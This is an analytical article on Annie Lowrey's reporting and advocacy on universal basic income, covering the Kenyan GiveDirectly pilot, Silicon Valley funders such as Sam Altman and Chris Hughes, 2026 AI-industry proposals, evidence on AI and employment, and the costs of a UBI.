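# Annie Lowrey on Silicon Valley's support for basic income and the pilots it paid for

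## Annie Lowrey's reporting and the idea of a basic income

Annie Lowrey is an American journalist who writes about economic policy for The Atlantic. She supports universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every adult with no conditions or means test. In the mid-2010s, several wealthy or influential people in the technology industry began to back UBI trials, partly because they worried that AI and automation would put many people out of work. They included Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, and Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook. Lowrey reported on these backers and on a Kenyan village where one trial was under way, and the following year she published a book in favour of the policy.

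Lowrey was born in 1984 and studied at Harvard. She worked for The Washington Independent, joined Slate in 2010 and wrote its Moneybox column, and then covered economic policy for The New York Times. News of her move to The Atlantic came in February 2017, the same week as her long magazine article on basic income. She was first a contributing editor there and later a staff writer. In *Exploring the Future of UBI*, an interview with Spotlight on Poverty, Lowrey said she had come across the idea before, but it caught her attention when Silicon Valley, people working on poverty in low-income countries, and the far left in western Europe all took it up at the same time.

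The pieces that matter here are these:

- **2013, The New York Times.** Lowrey's first article on the subject dealt with the Swiss referendum on a basic income. It came just before the surge of international interest, according to Basic Income News' *Annie Lowrey basic income unlocks societal discussion* (2018).
- **23 February 2017, The New York Times Magazine.** "The Future of Not Working" is the report from Kenya. It ran in an issue on the future of work, as Innovations for Poverty Action's *GiveDirectly Featured in The New York Times Magazine* (2017) records.
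- **July 2018.** For the book *Give People Money* Lowrey travelled to Kenya, India, South Korea and Silicon Valley, by the account of its publisher, Penguin Random House. The Financial Times and McKinsey shortlisted it for their business book of the year.
- **May 2023, The Atlantic.** Lowrey called for a UBI to get ahead of the inequality that AI might cause. The article quotes the labour economist David Autor on the threat to the middle tier of white-collar jobs, as MIT's *Annie Lowrey of The Atlantic calls for UBI to preempt AI-induced inequality* (2023) notes. That November Lowrey also discussed UBI and AI at Claremont McKenna College.
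- **August 2026.** *The Time Tax*, Lowrey's second book, is about the hours that government paperwork takes from people, and from poor people above all. Kirkus Reviews' *The Time Tax* calls it "a persuasive work of advocacy journalism".

The 2017 article is mostly reporting. From 2018 on, Lowrey writes as an advocate of basic income who also reports, so she presents the facts in her book and later articles as part of an argument for it.

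### What counts as a basic income

Lowrey describes a UBI in brief as a pension that everybody gets. In KERA's *What would happen if all Americans were guaranteed a monthly income*, an interview for a Texas public radio station, she compared it to Social Security, the US state pension. The comparison fits in that both pay regularly, but eligibility for Social Security depends on age and work history, and eligibility for a UBI does not. The idea long predates current worries about robots. The Journalist's Resource traces it to Thomas More, who in 1516 discussed a guaranteed income as a way to stop petty theft, and to Thomas Paine, who in 1797 proposed a lump sum for everyone at 21 and annual payments later in life.

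An example shows how a UBI differs from the aid that already exists. Take a mother who lives alone with two children, and three schemes with invented round numbers:

- The UBI pays her $12,000 a year. That is $1,000 a month, which is also the title that Lowrey, in *Give People Money*, gave to the last chapter.
- The means-tested benefit, meaning one that depends on having a low income, pays the same $12,000 if she earns nothing. It then shrinks by 50 cents for every dollar she earns.
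- The third scheme has the shape of the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a US tax refund that tops up the pay of low earners. It adds 40 cents to each dollar she earns up to $15,000, stays at $6,000 until her earnings reach $20,000, and then shrinks by 20 cents per dollar.

| Her earnings in a year | UBI | Means-tested benefit | EITC-style credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
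| $10,000 | $12,000 | $7,000 | $4,000 |
| $30,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $0 |

The top row matters most to anyone who fears technological unemployment, the lasting loss of jobs to machines or software. A mother who loses her job and can't find another gets nothing from the EITC, because the credit goes only to people with earnings. She does get the means-tested benefit, but it falls by half of what she earns when she returns to work, so a $10,000 job leaves her only $5,000 better off. Under the UBI, the same job leaves her $10,000 better off.

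The table leaves out the taxes needed to fund the payments. If the government raised the tax on a $60,000 income by $12,000, the mother in the bottom row would gain nothing overall, and the UBI would look much like a negative income tax, in which the tax office tops up incomes below a set level. Lowrey explained the negative income tax to Spotlight on Poverty with her own hypothetical example, a household whose income the tax system raises from $5,000 to $7,000, and pointed to similar experiments in Seattle and Denver. In the same interview she conceded that a payment to everyone is not progressive in itself.

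People often confuse UBI with guaranteed income and cash transfers. A guaranteed income is regular, unconditional cash for a chosen group, usually people on low incomes. Most American "basic income" pilots are guaranteed incomes. The best-known one, in Stockton, California, paid just over 100 low-income residents for two years. Smith (2026), in *Elon Musk Has a Point on the AI Economy*, still describes it as a venture into universal basic income. "Cash transfer" is the broadest term and covers any aid given as money rather than as goods, services or vouchers. A single grant to one poor family is a cash transfer but not a UBI. Staff at the Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, made a similar distinction when they explained a donation. They described UBI as a form of cash transfer that is "regular, long-term, a meaningful amount, and available to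 everyone" (quoted in Basic Income News, 2017).

### The village

The scheme that Lowrey went to see came close to that description, though only within one small place. In October 2016 GiveDirectly, a charity that sends money to poor people without conditions, had begun paying the residents of a village in western Kenya. Cheney (2017), in *Early insights from the first field test of universal basic income*, reported that each of 95 adults was to receive 2,280 shillings a month, about $22, for 12 years. The village had around 220 inhabitants, according to the summary of Lowrey's article in the University of Notre Dame's *The Future of Not Working*, so the adults' money also had to support many children. GiveDirectly normally makes one transfer per household, but here it paid every adult separately, as a true UBI would.

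The monthly payment of $22 was deliberately small. Michael Faye, GiveDirectly's chairman, said in NPR's *How to fix poverty* (2017) that it matched Kenya's food poverty line, the monthly cost of a basic basket of food for one person. NPR's reporter found mud-brick huts without running water, and people who had been living on less than $2 a day. The charity asked NPR to withhold the village's name to protect the residents, and Lowrey's article does not name it either.

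Much of what people told Lowrey they planned to buy was equipment or stock for earning more. Devex's *What does early data tell us* remarked that the article was headlined "The Future of Not Working" even though the recipients in it were investing in businesses. GiveDirectly's *What it's like to receive a basic income* (2017), which the charity published on the same day as the article, gives a similar picture from its own surveys. A man of 40 had spent his whole first transfer on a fishing net and a float. Another had bought a goat. A man of 70 had paid for clean water, food, soap and school fees. Around 81% of those who answered planned to save some of the money, most of them through "table banking", in which the members of a group pay in every month and take turns to collect the whole pot. One such group wanted every member to end up with a cow. A woman in a focus group was not saving because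 she had debts and went straight to the market when the money arrived.

All of this evidence is early and friendly. The payments were four months old, and the organisation sending the money also asked the survey questions. Few people would admit to wasting the money in that setting. This makes an outside reporter's account valuable, and Lowrey did record a stolen payment and threats between neighbours. Joe Huston and Caroline Teti, who led the project and wrote GiveDirectly's post, mention neither, though they report a focus-group member's warning that fights would break out if the charity paid only some villagers. Two incidents in one village cannot show how common such trouble is, but they do show that universal payment did not prevent it altogether.

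In her article, Lowrey cited an estimate by Laurence Chandy and Brina Seidel of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that it would take $66 billion a year to lift everyone in the world over the poverty line. She compared this to what Americans spend on lottery tickets, and to half of the world's foreign aid. Within about a week, an economist replied on a World Bank blog that the figure assumes the donor knows who is poor and exactly how far below the line each person is, and hands over precisely the difference, which nobody can do. The economist cited a study of nine sub-Saharan countries by Caitlin Brown, Martin Ravallion and Dominique van de Walle, who set the budget at the amount that would end poverty if every payment were perfectly aimed. With that budget, a universal payment reduced the poverty rate from 20% to only 17.1%, and the best practical method of targeting reduced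 it to 15.4%.

The objection is sound. The $66 billion figure assumes perfect means-testing, whereas a UBI would cost far more because much of the money would go to people who are not poor. By the same economist's calculation, giving everyone on earth 75 cents a day, roughly what the villagers received, would cost about $2 trillion a year, or 30 times the figure in the article.

### From Kenya to California

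Lowrey presented the village as part of a larger story that began in California, where some of the money came from and where some donors saw a basic income as an answer to automation. The funding does connect the two places, but the village offers little evidence about automation. Payments to subsistence farmers and fishermen who had never had steady wages can show what $22 a month does for the very poor, but rather little about what a monthly cheque would do for an American who lost a job to software. Some of the donors knew this. The Omidyar Network's staff, explaining their grant, wrote that the Kenyan project had more to do with relieving poverty than with "jobs displaced by technological change", and that the firm would look for other studies to support.

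Lowrey reported that GiveDirectly had by then raised $24 million for its basic income project, part of it from founders of Facebook, Instagram and eBay. This matches what the charity told Basic Income News that month, that it was just over $6 million short of the $30 million it needed to extend the payments to 200 villages. The eBay money came through the Omidyar Network and was at most $493,000, less than 2% of the full budget. GiveDirectly also spoke of thousands of ordinary donors. Much larger sums went to the charity as a whole. Inside Philanthropy's *This Idea for Fighting Global Poverty Keeps Getting Hotter*, which lists Hughes among the charity's backers, reports that Dustin Moskovitz, another Facebook co-founder, and Cari Tuna had given it over $47 million since 2012. That is almost twice what the basic income project had raised from all its donors.

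Lowrey also reported on a $10 million, two-year initiative by Hughes. This was the Economic Security Project, which Hughes launched on 8 December 2016 with co-chairs Natalie Foster and Dorian Warren, as Basic Income News reported at the time. Its first grants came to a little over half a million dollars and went mostly to research and campaigning, whereas GiveDirectly's donors were funding monthly payments. According to the project's announcement (Economic Security Project, 2016), the Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, would model the effect of cash stipends on the whole economy and study public opinion, and the Center for Popular Democracy would explore campaigns for a stronger safety net.

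The third item in Lowrey's account was a plan by Y Combinator to pay 1,000 families in California and a second state. Her article does not mention the incubator's smaller trial in Oakland. Business Insider's *The inside story of one man's mission* describes a plan to give 100 families there between $1,000 and $2,000 a month, and quotes Altman as saying that the larger study would follow only if this pilot went well.

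## The technologists' case for cash payments

Y Combinator's basic income study began as a job advertisement. Altman (2016), in *Basic Income*, a short post on the incubator's blog that January, asked for one researcher to spend five years on the subject and explained why it was worth studying. Together with Altman's other remarks from that spring, the argument runs like this:

1. Technology keeps removing traditional jobs. At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference, Altman described a world in which technology would "eliminate jobs faster than we can create them", as The Next Web (2016) reported.
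2. The same technology creates "massive new wealth". Altman (2016), in *Moving Forward on Basic Income*, a post from May that Elizabeth Rhodes and Matt Krisiloff also signed, added that the cost of living should fall dramatically. A payment that looks too expensive today would then become affordable.
3. Some version of a basic income therefore arrives "at a national scale". Altman was "fairly confident" of this.
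4. There was "fairly little data" on how it would work, so research should start early.

The case for a trial holds even if the forecast is wrong, because a study costs very little next to a national programme and its results would be useful to anyone who cares about poverty. Altman wanted to know whether people who receive the money play video games or create new things, whether they are happy, and whether they produce more economic value than they receive. He also had reasons for supporting a basic income that were unrelated to robots. He thought that in 50 years it would seem ridiculous that society had used the fear of hunger to motivate people, and he did not believe that equality of opportunity was possible without some form of guaranteed income.

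The weak point in the case is that Altman did not explain why a government would tax the new wealth and hand it out through a national programme, even if that wealth made a basic income affordable. In the May post, he and his colleagues admitted that they did not yet know "how it should look or how to pay for it". Altman was also vague about timing. He told Business Insider that AI would leave governments no choice but to pay people in 10 to 100 years, which makes 2026 the earliest date.

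### Why cash, and why without conditions

Altman complained that bureaucracy and qualification requirements make existing American aid a poor approximation of a basic income. If everyone gets the same payment, no official has to check what a person earns, whether they are looking for work or what they buy. Krisiloff hoped that less bureaucracy and less government oversight would appeal to people of all political persuasions, according to Fortune (2016).

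The other half of the design argument is about freedom. Participants in the Oakland pilot could work, volunteer, do neither or leave the country, and still be paid. Altman and his colleagues hoped that people would use this security to train, find or create a better job, and plan ahead. But he told Business Insider that nobody should pass moral judgement on how people spend their time, even if they spend all of it on video games. He also didn't want to limit what anyone could earn on top of the payment, which he described as a floor, and he insisted that this was not socialism. He was "almost sure" that inequality would get much worse in a world with a basic income, and he was willing to accept that for the sake of progress.

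The administrative saving is small next to the cost of the payments. In *On UBI, UBW, and UEW*, a sceptical post on a personal politics blog, Rajan (2026) cites a calculation by Ed Dolan, who favours a UBI. If the US government closed every means-tested programme outside health care and divided their budgets equally, each person would get $1,582 a year. That is about 13% of the $12,000 a year that American advocates often have in mind, and people who now depend on those programmes could easily end up worse off.

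Altman also described two different purposes for basic income in 2016. In a tweet that May, he called it "a cushion and a smooth transition to the jobs of the future", assuming that there would be such jobs. He told Business Insider about a society that no longer needs everyone to work. A payment of $1,000 a month could plausibly support someone between jobs, but it would leave most American households far poorer than they are now if it permanently replaced their wages.

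### Hughes and the turn to tax credits

*Facebook cofounder Chris Hughes has a $2.5 trillion plan* (Wartzman, 2019) describes how each founder of the Economic Security Project came to basic income. Hughes discovered it as a GiveDirectly donor and board member. Natalie Foster was looking for ways to protect workers from automation and AI. Dorian Warren, a political scientist, had long thought about Martin Luther King's support for a guaranteed income. When they started the project, all three were drawn to a federal UBI of perhaps $1,000 a month.

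Automation seems to have mattered less to Hughes than to Foster. In the 2018 book *Fair Shot* he blamed "rapid technological advances, globalization, and financialization" for undermining the middle class and people on lower incomes. His main example was the "winner-take-all" economy that had made Facebook, Google and Amazon so large and made him rich. He complained that millions of people with jobs had low and unsteady incomes, so his argument did not depend on a forecast about robots. Wartzman supports the complaint with figures from a time of low unemployment, when nearly half of American wage earners made less than $30,000 a year and four in ten people did not have $400 for an emergency.

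By 2019 the project was working mainly to expand the EITC. The plan would reach 64 million households, two and a half times as many as before, at an extra cost of $2.5 trillion over ten years. That is roughly $3,900 per household per year, about a third of what a $1,000-a-month UBI would pay a single adult. Families could choose to receive the credit monthly instead of once a year, which would help people whose pay varies. Low-income students and people caring for a relative at home would count as working.

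The founders changed course because they could not imagine Washington agreeing to unconditional cash while the Trump administration was trying to add work requirements to Medicaid and food stamps. Warren said they wanted to improve people's lives "sooner rather than later", and acknowledged that some UBI supporters saw them as "moderate sellouts". The project still supported basic income and kept paying for trials in Stockton and in Jackson, Mississippi. But its experience counts against the third step of Altman's argument, because a well-funded group that wanted a national UBI had studied the politics closely and concluded that one was not coming soon.

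The new plan also fitted Hughes's diagnosis better than it fitted Altman's, because the EITC is mainly for people who have jobs, even with a wider definition of work.

In 2025 Foster, by then the project's president, discussed AI again in The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*. The article responded to Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate all work. He had suggested that laid-off workers could live well on a UBI funded by the wealth that AI creates. The magazine called this kind of reassurance "cavalier at best" and accused the industry of liking UBI for the wrong reasons. Foster's comments were milder. She still wanted a floor under everyone's income, but she pointed out that a few powerful companies were shaping the future of AI without regulation, and that the country needed a policy for those concentrated markets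 as well as a social policy. To get a UBI, she said, "we just need the political will," which meant voters would have to elect people willing to enact it.

In the same article, Michael Tubbs, the former mayor of Stockton, went further and argued that everyone should own a stake in AI because its value comes from everyone's data and experience.

### What the industry wants in 2026

Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that Altman told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, in an interview on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in UBI as strongly as he once had. According to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Altman now thinks that fixed cash payments are not enough on their own, and that citizens should also hold either a share in a public wealth fund or "universal basic compute",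 an allotment of the computing power that runs AI. In an interview that Rajan quotes, Altman explained to the podcaster Theo Von that he wanted "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", which would grow in value over time.

This fits what he expected in 2016. If inequality can still grow "a lot, lot worse" under a basic income, people who live on a fixed payment fall further behind every year, while people who own part of the economy gain as it grows. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* puts the argument in terms of labour and capital. It argues that as machines produce more of the value, wealth goes to those who "own the robots", so the remedy is to spread ownership.

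OpenAI, which Altman runs, proposed a Public Wealth Fund along these lines in an April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's admission that the gains might concentrate "within a small number of firms like OpenAI". The fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper describes its ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

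The amounts under discussion are small. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports industry estimates that companies might voluntarily donate 1% to 5% of their equity. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Altman was floating 5% from each leading AI company in July. Investors valued OpenAI at a little over $850 billion in June, so a 5% stake would have been worth about $43 billion, or around $125 for each American. The yearly income from those shares would be a fraction of that. Other companies' gifts would add to the total, and the shares could rise a great deal or fall, but someone who has just lost a job needs money for rent that month.

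Altman's earlier plan was much bolder. In a 2021 essay he proposed that the government tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares, and private land at about the same rate. He thought this could pay every American adult $13,500 a year within a decade. In two years, a company would hand over as much under that tax as it would in total under the 2026 proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders has gone much further, with a bill that would compel AI companies to transfer 50% of their equity. Nolan quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on AI risks, who says that neither side has settled who would run such a fund, whether it would vote its shares or how a dividend would reach households.

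Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, promises much more. In a post that Rajan quotes, he wrote that "Universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques was the best answer to unemployment caused by AI. He expects work to become optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10, with no poverty and no need to save. Altman disagrees about saving and said in August that money would still matter in a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026). Musk acknowledges that the transition and the fair sharing of the benefits are uncertain, Puri reported in October in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Everyone Rich and Provide Better Healthcare* (2026).

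Musk's statements are hard to reconcile. At a White House event in late September, he predicted that AI would transform jobs rather than destroy them and would increase demand for human labour, according to Hilotin's *Elon Musk* (2026). If he is right, AI would cause little of the unemployment that the cheques are meant to address.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets the clearest conditions for cash payments. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that governments should first try to prevent lasting job loss. They should measure it better, reward employers for keeping staff, and offer wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If the loss is still large, and demand for labour falls permanently, he thinks long-term income support for much of the workforce will probably be necessary. A UBI is one option,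 and taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for it. Amodei also thinks money is the smaller part of the problem, since people without work would still need purpose and agency.

Anthropic turned this into a scale. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company page with the same title as the essay, has recommendations for three levels of unemployment:

- At roughly 5%, the measures include training grants, wage insurance and wider access to investment accounts that could hold stakes in AI companies.
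- At 10%, the priority is more generous unemployment insurance.
- At unprecedented levels, the government would have to replace the incomes of a large share of the workforce. Basic income appears only here, as something the response "might include", next to public wealth funds and other ways of sharing equity.

The futurist Martin Ford argued to Al Jazeera that payments would also sustain consumer demand, as *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) recounts. Companies need customers, and most customers get their money from jobs. If jobs stop providing that money, something else has to, or businesses will have nobody to sell to. This gives even the owners of AI companies a reason to want some kind of redistribution, though each company would prefer the others to pay for it.

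### Is AI causing lasting unemployment?

So far there is little sign in the overall figures that AI is replacing workers. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares American occupations by how much of their work AI could affect. Since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group. Only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey reported that AI had any effect on their employment, and as many of those firms had gained staff as had lost them.

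Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July, in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, that Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, had found no significant impact from AI on the US labour market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned in May 2025 that AI could push it to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. His forecast could still come true, since it runs until 2030, but McCrory does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably in the next year.

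The evidence of harm is about young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP, which separate workers by age and occupation. They found that employment among early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had dropped notably since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Unemployment among new graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years, about twice the rise in either of the groups SIEPR compared them with.

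These results do not contradict the overall figures, because workers at the start of their careers are a small part of the labour force, and a firm can stop hiring juniors without laying anyone off. The cause is still disputed. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and two other studies found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT came out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for such influences, the decline among entry-level workers became notable only from 2024. SIEPR's economists find an effect of AI more plausible from then on, because the models were much better and more firms used them. A review for Brookings is more cautious and calls claims of harm to particular groups premature, partly because researchers' measures of exposure conflict.

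Employers' announcements are weaker evidence. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, counted 87,000 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and May 2026, according to Mureithi (2026), in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*. That is about 0.05% of the American labour force. The count may also be too high, because chief executives would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic. But it leaves out jobs that firms never advertised, and human resources executives told researchers that they see more of AI's effect there than in layoffs.

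The Brookings reviewer warns that even solid findings about today's models could soon be obsolete, because the technology is improving so quickly, and past technologies took years or decades to show up in economic data. Altman's 2016 forecast allowed for up to a century. But in June 2026 the US unemployment rate was still below the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, so anyone who wants a national UBI now needs a reason other than mass unemployment, such as Hughes's concern about people whose jobs pay too little.

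## Lowrey's reading of the tech donors and her own case

Lowrey judges the donors in a single sentence of the 2017 article. Silicon Valley had become obsessed with basic income, Lowrey wrote, "for reasons simultaneously generous and self-interested, as a palliative" for the turbulence its inventions might cause. A palliative eases symptoms without treating the disease, so the word implies much of what critics later argued at greater length.

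There is good evidence that the tech donors acted out of generosity. Google's charitable arm gave GiveDirectly $2.4 million after a chance meeting in 2012, and two Facebook founders had already given six-figure sums. At that time the charity sent lump sums to the poorest families in Kenyan villages and had no basic income project, so it is hard to see these gifts as a defence of AI.

Self-interest is harder to show, and Lowrey quotes no donor who admits to it. Her main evidence is a speech Altman gave in December 2016 at a gathering about poverty whose hosts included Stanford and the White House. Altman began with poverty and ended up talking about a technological revolution on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Lowrey thought all this philanthropy raised the questions of whether Silicon Valley was about to put the world out of work and whether it would then owe the world a solution.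 If it does owe one, a UBI funded by taxpayers would be a cheap way for the industry to provide it. Lowrey was kinder in her interview with Spotlight on Poverty the following year. She said the people building AI "got really afraid" of unemployment at 50% or even 10%, and looked for something that would support everyone.

Other writers were more specific about what the industry stood to gain. Heller (2018), in *Who Really Stands to Win from Universal Basic Income?*, suggests that a UBI appeals to the very rich because it has a fixed price and brings no new regulations, eases their guilt about getting richer, and lets the winners believe they won on merit, since everyone starts with a boost. Heller is guessing at their motives, and exempts Hughes, who attributes much of his own fortune to luck. Elrod (2018), writing in the magazine Dissent, saw UBI as part of the sales pitch of big technology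 companies, which now have to sell policy as well as products.

Lowrey also asked donors to the Kenyan project why they had given. Many described their interest as purely philanthropic. Others wanted to learn about UBI, to prove that it could work, and to show people "the human face of a hypothetical policy fix". She doesn't say how many were in each group. Donors who simply want to relieve poverty have succeeded once the money arrives, but those who want proof need results that will persuade voters in rich countries, and have a reason to be disappointed by bad ones. Finding out whether UBI works is also a different aim from proving that it does, and Lowrey found both among the donors interested in UBI itself.

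### The case in *Give People Money*

The first chapter takes up the technologists' forecast. At the Detroit auto show, Lowrey walked past one driverless car after another, and she cites an Obama White House estimate that such vehicles could eliminate between 2.2 and 3.1 million jobs. Detroit had already seen similar job losses. The three big carmakers employed more than 400,000 people in Michigan in the 1950s, and the state now has about 160,000 auto workers, though Lowrey attributes part of the fall to offshoring. She writes that the only question was when machines would start putting people out of work.

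Lowrey does not rest her own case on technological unemployment. She writes that the argument for a UBI as a defence against it "felt hyperbolic—or at least premature—to me", a passage quoted in *What Money Can Buy*, Covert's (2018) review for The Nation. She told Spotlight on Poverty that she doubted the argument because, if machines were replacing workers on a large scale, the statistics would show productivity and GDP rising along with unemployment. She did not see that pattern in 2018 and thought it might be 50 or 100 years away.

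This gave her an answer to a complaint economists were already making. Project Syndicate's *The Pie-in-the-Sky UBI* had warned that talk of a jobless future would distract policymakers from the problems workers have now, and Lowrey's case is mostly about those problems.

About 41 million Americans lived below the poverty line in 2016, and $1,000 a month would lift many of them above it. Lowrey told Spotlight on Poverty that she thought this was "the soundest argument". It is a strong argument for giving people cash, but a weaker one for paying everybody. Covert reports that $250 a month for each child would cut child poverty by about 40%. For the country's roughly 73 million children, that would cost about $220 billion a year, or about 7% of the cost of giving every adult $1,000 a month. One reviewer of Lowrey's book found her convincing on poverty and on cash, but thought she did not come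 close to showing that a UBI was the best way to get cash to the poor.

Lowrey argues that a basic income would let people refuse bad jobs and hold out for better pay. In the interview with KERA, she gave the example of a dangerous job handling toxic materials for $8 an hour, which someone with $1,000 a month could turn down. She also raised the possibility that an employer would instead cut wages by $750 because the worker had the $1,000.

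That fear goes back to Speenhamland, an English village where magistrates in 1795 began topping up poor families' incomes to a fixed level. Heller recounts that Marx later complained the scheme had kept wages low. Under such a top-up, a worker whose employer cuts his pay by a shilling gets the shilling back from the parish and has little reason to object. A UBI works differently because it stays the same whatever he earns, so he loses the whole shilling and has the means to leave.

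Covert accuses Lowrey of "vastly overselling" what a basic income can do, because few people could quit a fast-food job with only $12,000 a year to live on. Inflation has since widened the gap between the payment and the federal poverty line for a single person, from $140 in 2018 to $3,650 in 2025, when the line was $15,650. A single parent of two who received the UBI would still have to work about 39 hours a week at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 to get the family out of poverty.

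The best reply is that workers only need the money to last until they find a better job, and three months of rent and groceries takes much less than a lifetime's income. A UBI is therefore useful to someone with a bad boss if other local employers offer better terms, but much less useful if they all offer the same ones. Covert recommends combining a UBI with a federal job guarantee, under which the government would offer decent work to anyone who wanted it. Lowrey thought such a programme "might be a nightmare to run", which Covert calls glib. Covert wants a UBI as well because a job guarantee does nothing for people who are caring for relatives without pay.

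Lowrey argues that existing welfare fails people who need it. In Maine, she met people who badly needed government help but could not get through the paperwork. She objects to drug tests, work requirements, and programmes that favour the working poor over people without jobs. She also argues that a payment with the same rules everywhere would be fairer to Black Americans, because the states where more of them live tend to offer lower cash benefits and impose more conditions.

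Covert doubts that an equal payment could narrow racial gaps. Such a payment would narrow the gap in proportion, though not in dollars. A household earning $40,000 has 67% of the income of one earning $60,000. If each receives $12,000, that share rises to 72%. The taxes that pay for the UBI could narrow the gap further.

Lowrey's case rests on a moral argument that a UBI is a dividend on wealth everybody helped to create. Basic Income News describes the book as advocating an "ethos" more than a particular policy. She told Spotlight on Poverty that a UBI was not within "the scope of what's politically possible" in the United States, and that readers should watch for smaller changes, such as universal child grants or an end to work requirements.

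### What it would cost

The gross cost of a UBI is the monthly payment, times 12, times the number of adults. The United States has about 270 million adults in 2026:

- $1,000 × 12 × 270 million = $3.24 trillion a year
- $1,500 × 12 × 270 million = $4.86 trillion a year

The federal government spent about $7 trillion in 2025, so the smaller UBI would cost nearly half that amount and the larger one more than two-thirds. Only the larger payment would exceed the current poverty line for a single person.

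Reviewers of the book put the cost of paying $1,000 a month at $3.9 trillion a year. That figure covers all of the roughly 325 million U.S. residents in 2018, including children. Heller uses it even though he defines a UBI as a payment to every adult. Paying only adults would have cost about $3 trillion.

The net cost is lower, partly because most people would pay some of the money back in tax. Imagine a country of ten adults that pays each of them $12,000 and funds it with a new flat tax of 20% on earnings:

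| Number of adults | Earnings of each | UBI | New tax | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $4,000 | +$8,000 |
| 3 | $60,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $160,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 | −$20,000 |

The government pays out $120,000, but only $40,000 moves from one group to another. The three people in the middle pay for their own UBI. Advocates are right that the gross figure exaggerates the burden. But the tax rate is still 20%, on top of existing taxes, and that rate affects whether an extra hour of work is worth it.

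The other saving comes from closing programmes that the UBI would replace. Tax Notes, a publisher of tax news, discussed on its podcast a plan that would scale back existing cash benefits, add a carbon tax, and cover the remaining shortfall with a surtax of just over 9% on individuals and companies. A larger payment would need a higher surtax or deeper cuts, which would hurt current recipients. The average retired worker gets about $2,000 a month from Social Security, so replacing that with a UBI of $1,000 would halve the pension. Lowrey accepts that even if a UBI replaced Social Security and many anti-poverty programmes, federal spending would still have to rise by hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

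Lowrey answers the objection about cost in two ways. She lists possible taxes on income, carbon, estates and pollution, though Heller notes that she does not settle on most of the numbers. She also argues that lawmakers in Washington do not usually ask how they will pay for things they want. "The Bush tax cuts were not 'paid for,'" she writes, and neither were the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The second answer is much weaker. Official estimates put the Bush tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 at about $1.7 trillion over roughly a decade, and a UBI of $1,000 a month would cost nearly twice that total every year. A government can borrow for a war or a tax cut and deal with the debt later, but it can't borrow half its budget every year indefinitely.

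### From "premature" to "dystopian"

Lowrey considered the forecast premature in 2018, but her view changed as AI improved. In a May 2023 article, six months after ChatGPT came out, she called for a UBI to pre-empt the danger she saw in AI, which was inequality rather than a world without jobs. The article also drew on work by Autor and colleagues that, according to MIT's summary, found that most workers are in occupations that did not exist 80 years ago. That finding is a good reason to doubt that jobs will run out, but it doesn't show that the new ones will pay as well.

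The Atlantic published Lowrey's "The Worst-Case Future for White-Collar Workers" on 19 February 2026. According to a summary published the same day by the staffing firm 4 Corner Resources, her evidence was that people with bachelor's degrees made up a record 25% of the unemployed and that high school graduates were finding jobs faster than college graduates. Around four in ten American workers have a degree, so graduates are still less likely than others to be unemployed. Lowrey was not sure that the worst case would happen, but she worried that nobody would know what to do if it did. In an ordinary recession the government can cut interest rates and spend money until employers start hiring again, but that doesn't work if employers no longer need the workers' skills. She compared the danger to what happened to Detroit, Pittsburgh and Gary, Indiana, when manufacturing jobs disappeared.

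In the same essay, she calls UBI "a dystopian outcome, not a utopian one", citing the taxes it would need and Americans' attachment to work.

Lowrey's position here is mostly compatible with her book, even though the book's subtitle promises that a UBI would "Revolutionize Work, and Remake the World". In the book, she proposed $1,000 a month for people who would nearly all keep working, and defended it chiefly as a remedy for poverty. The essay is about people who lose professional careers and get a cheque instead. The median full-time worker in the United States earns about $1,200 a week. A UBI that replaced that wage, at $60,000 a year for every adult, would cost around $16 trillion, or roughly half of GDP. The government would also have to fund it while wages, which now provide most of the tax base, were collapsing. Neither of the two reasons she gives in the essay counts against using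 cash to relieve poverty.

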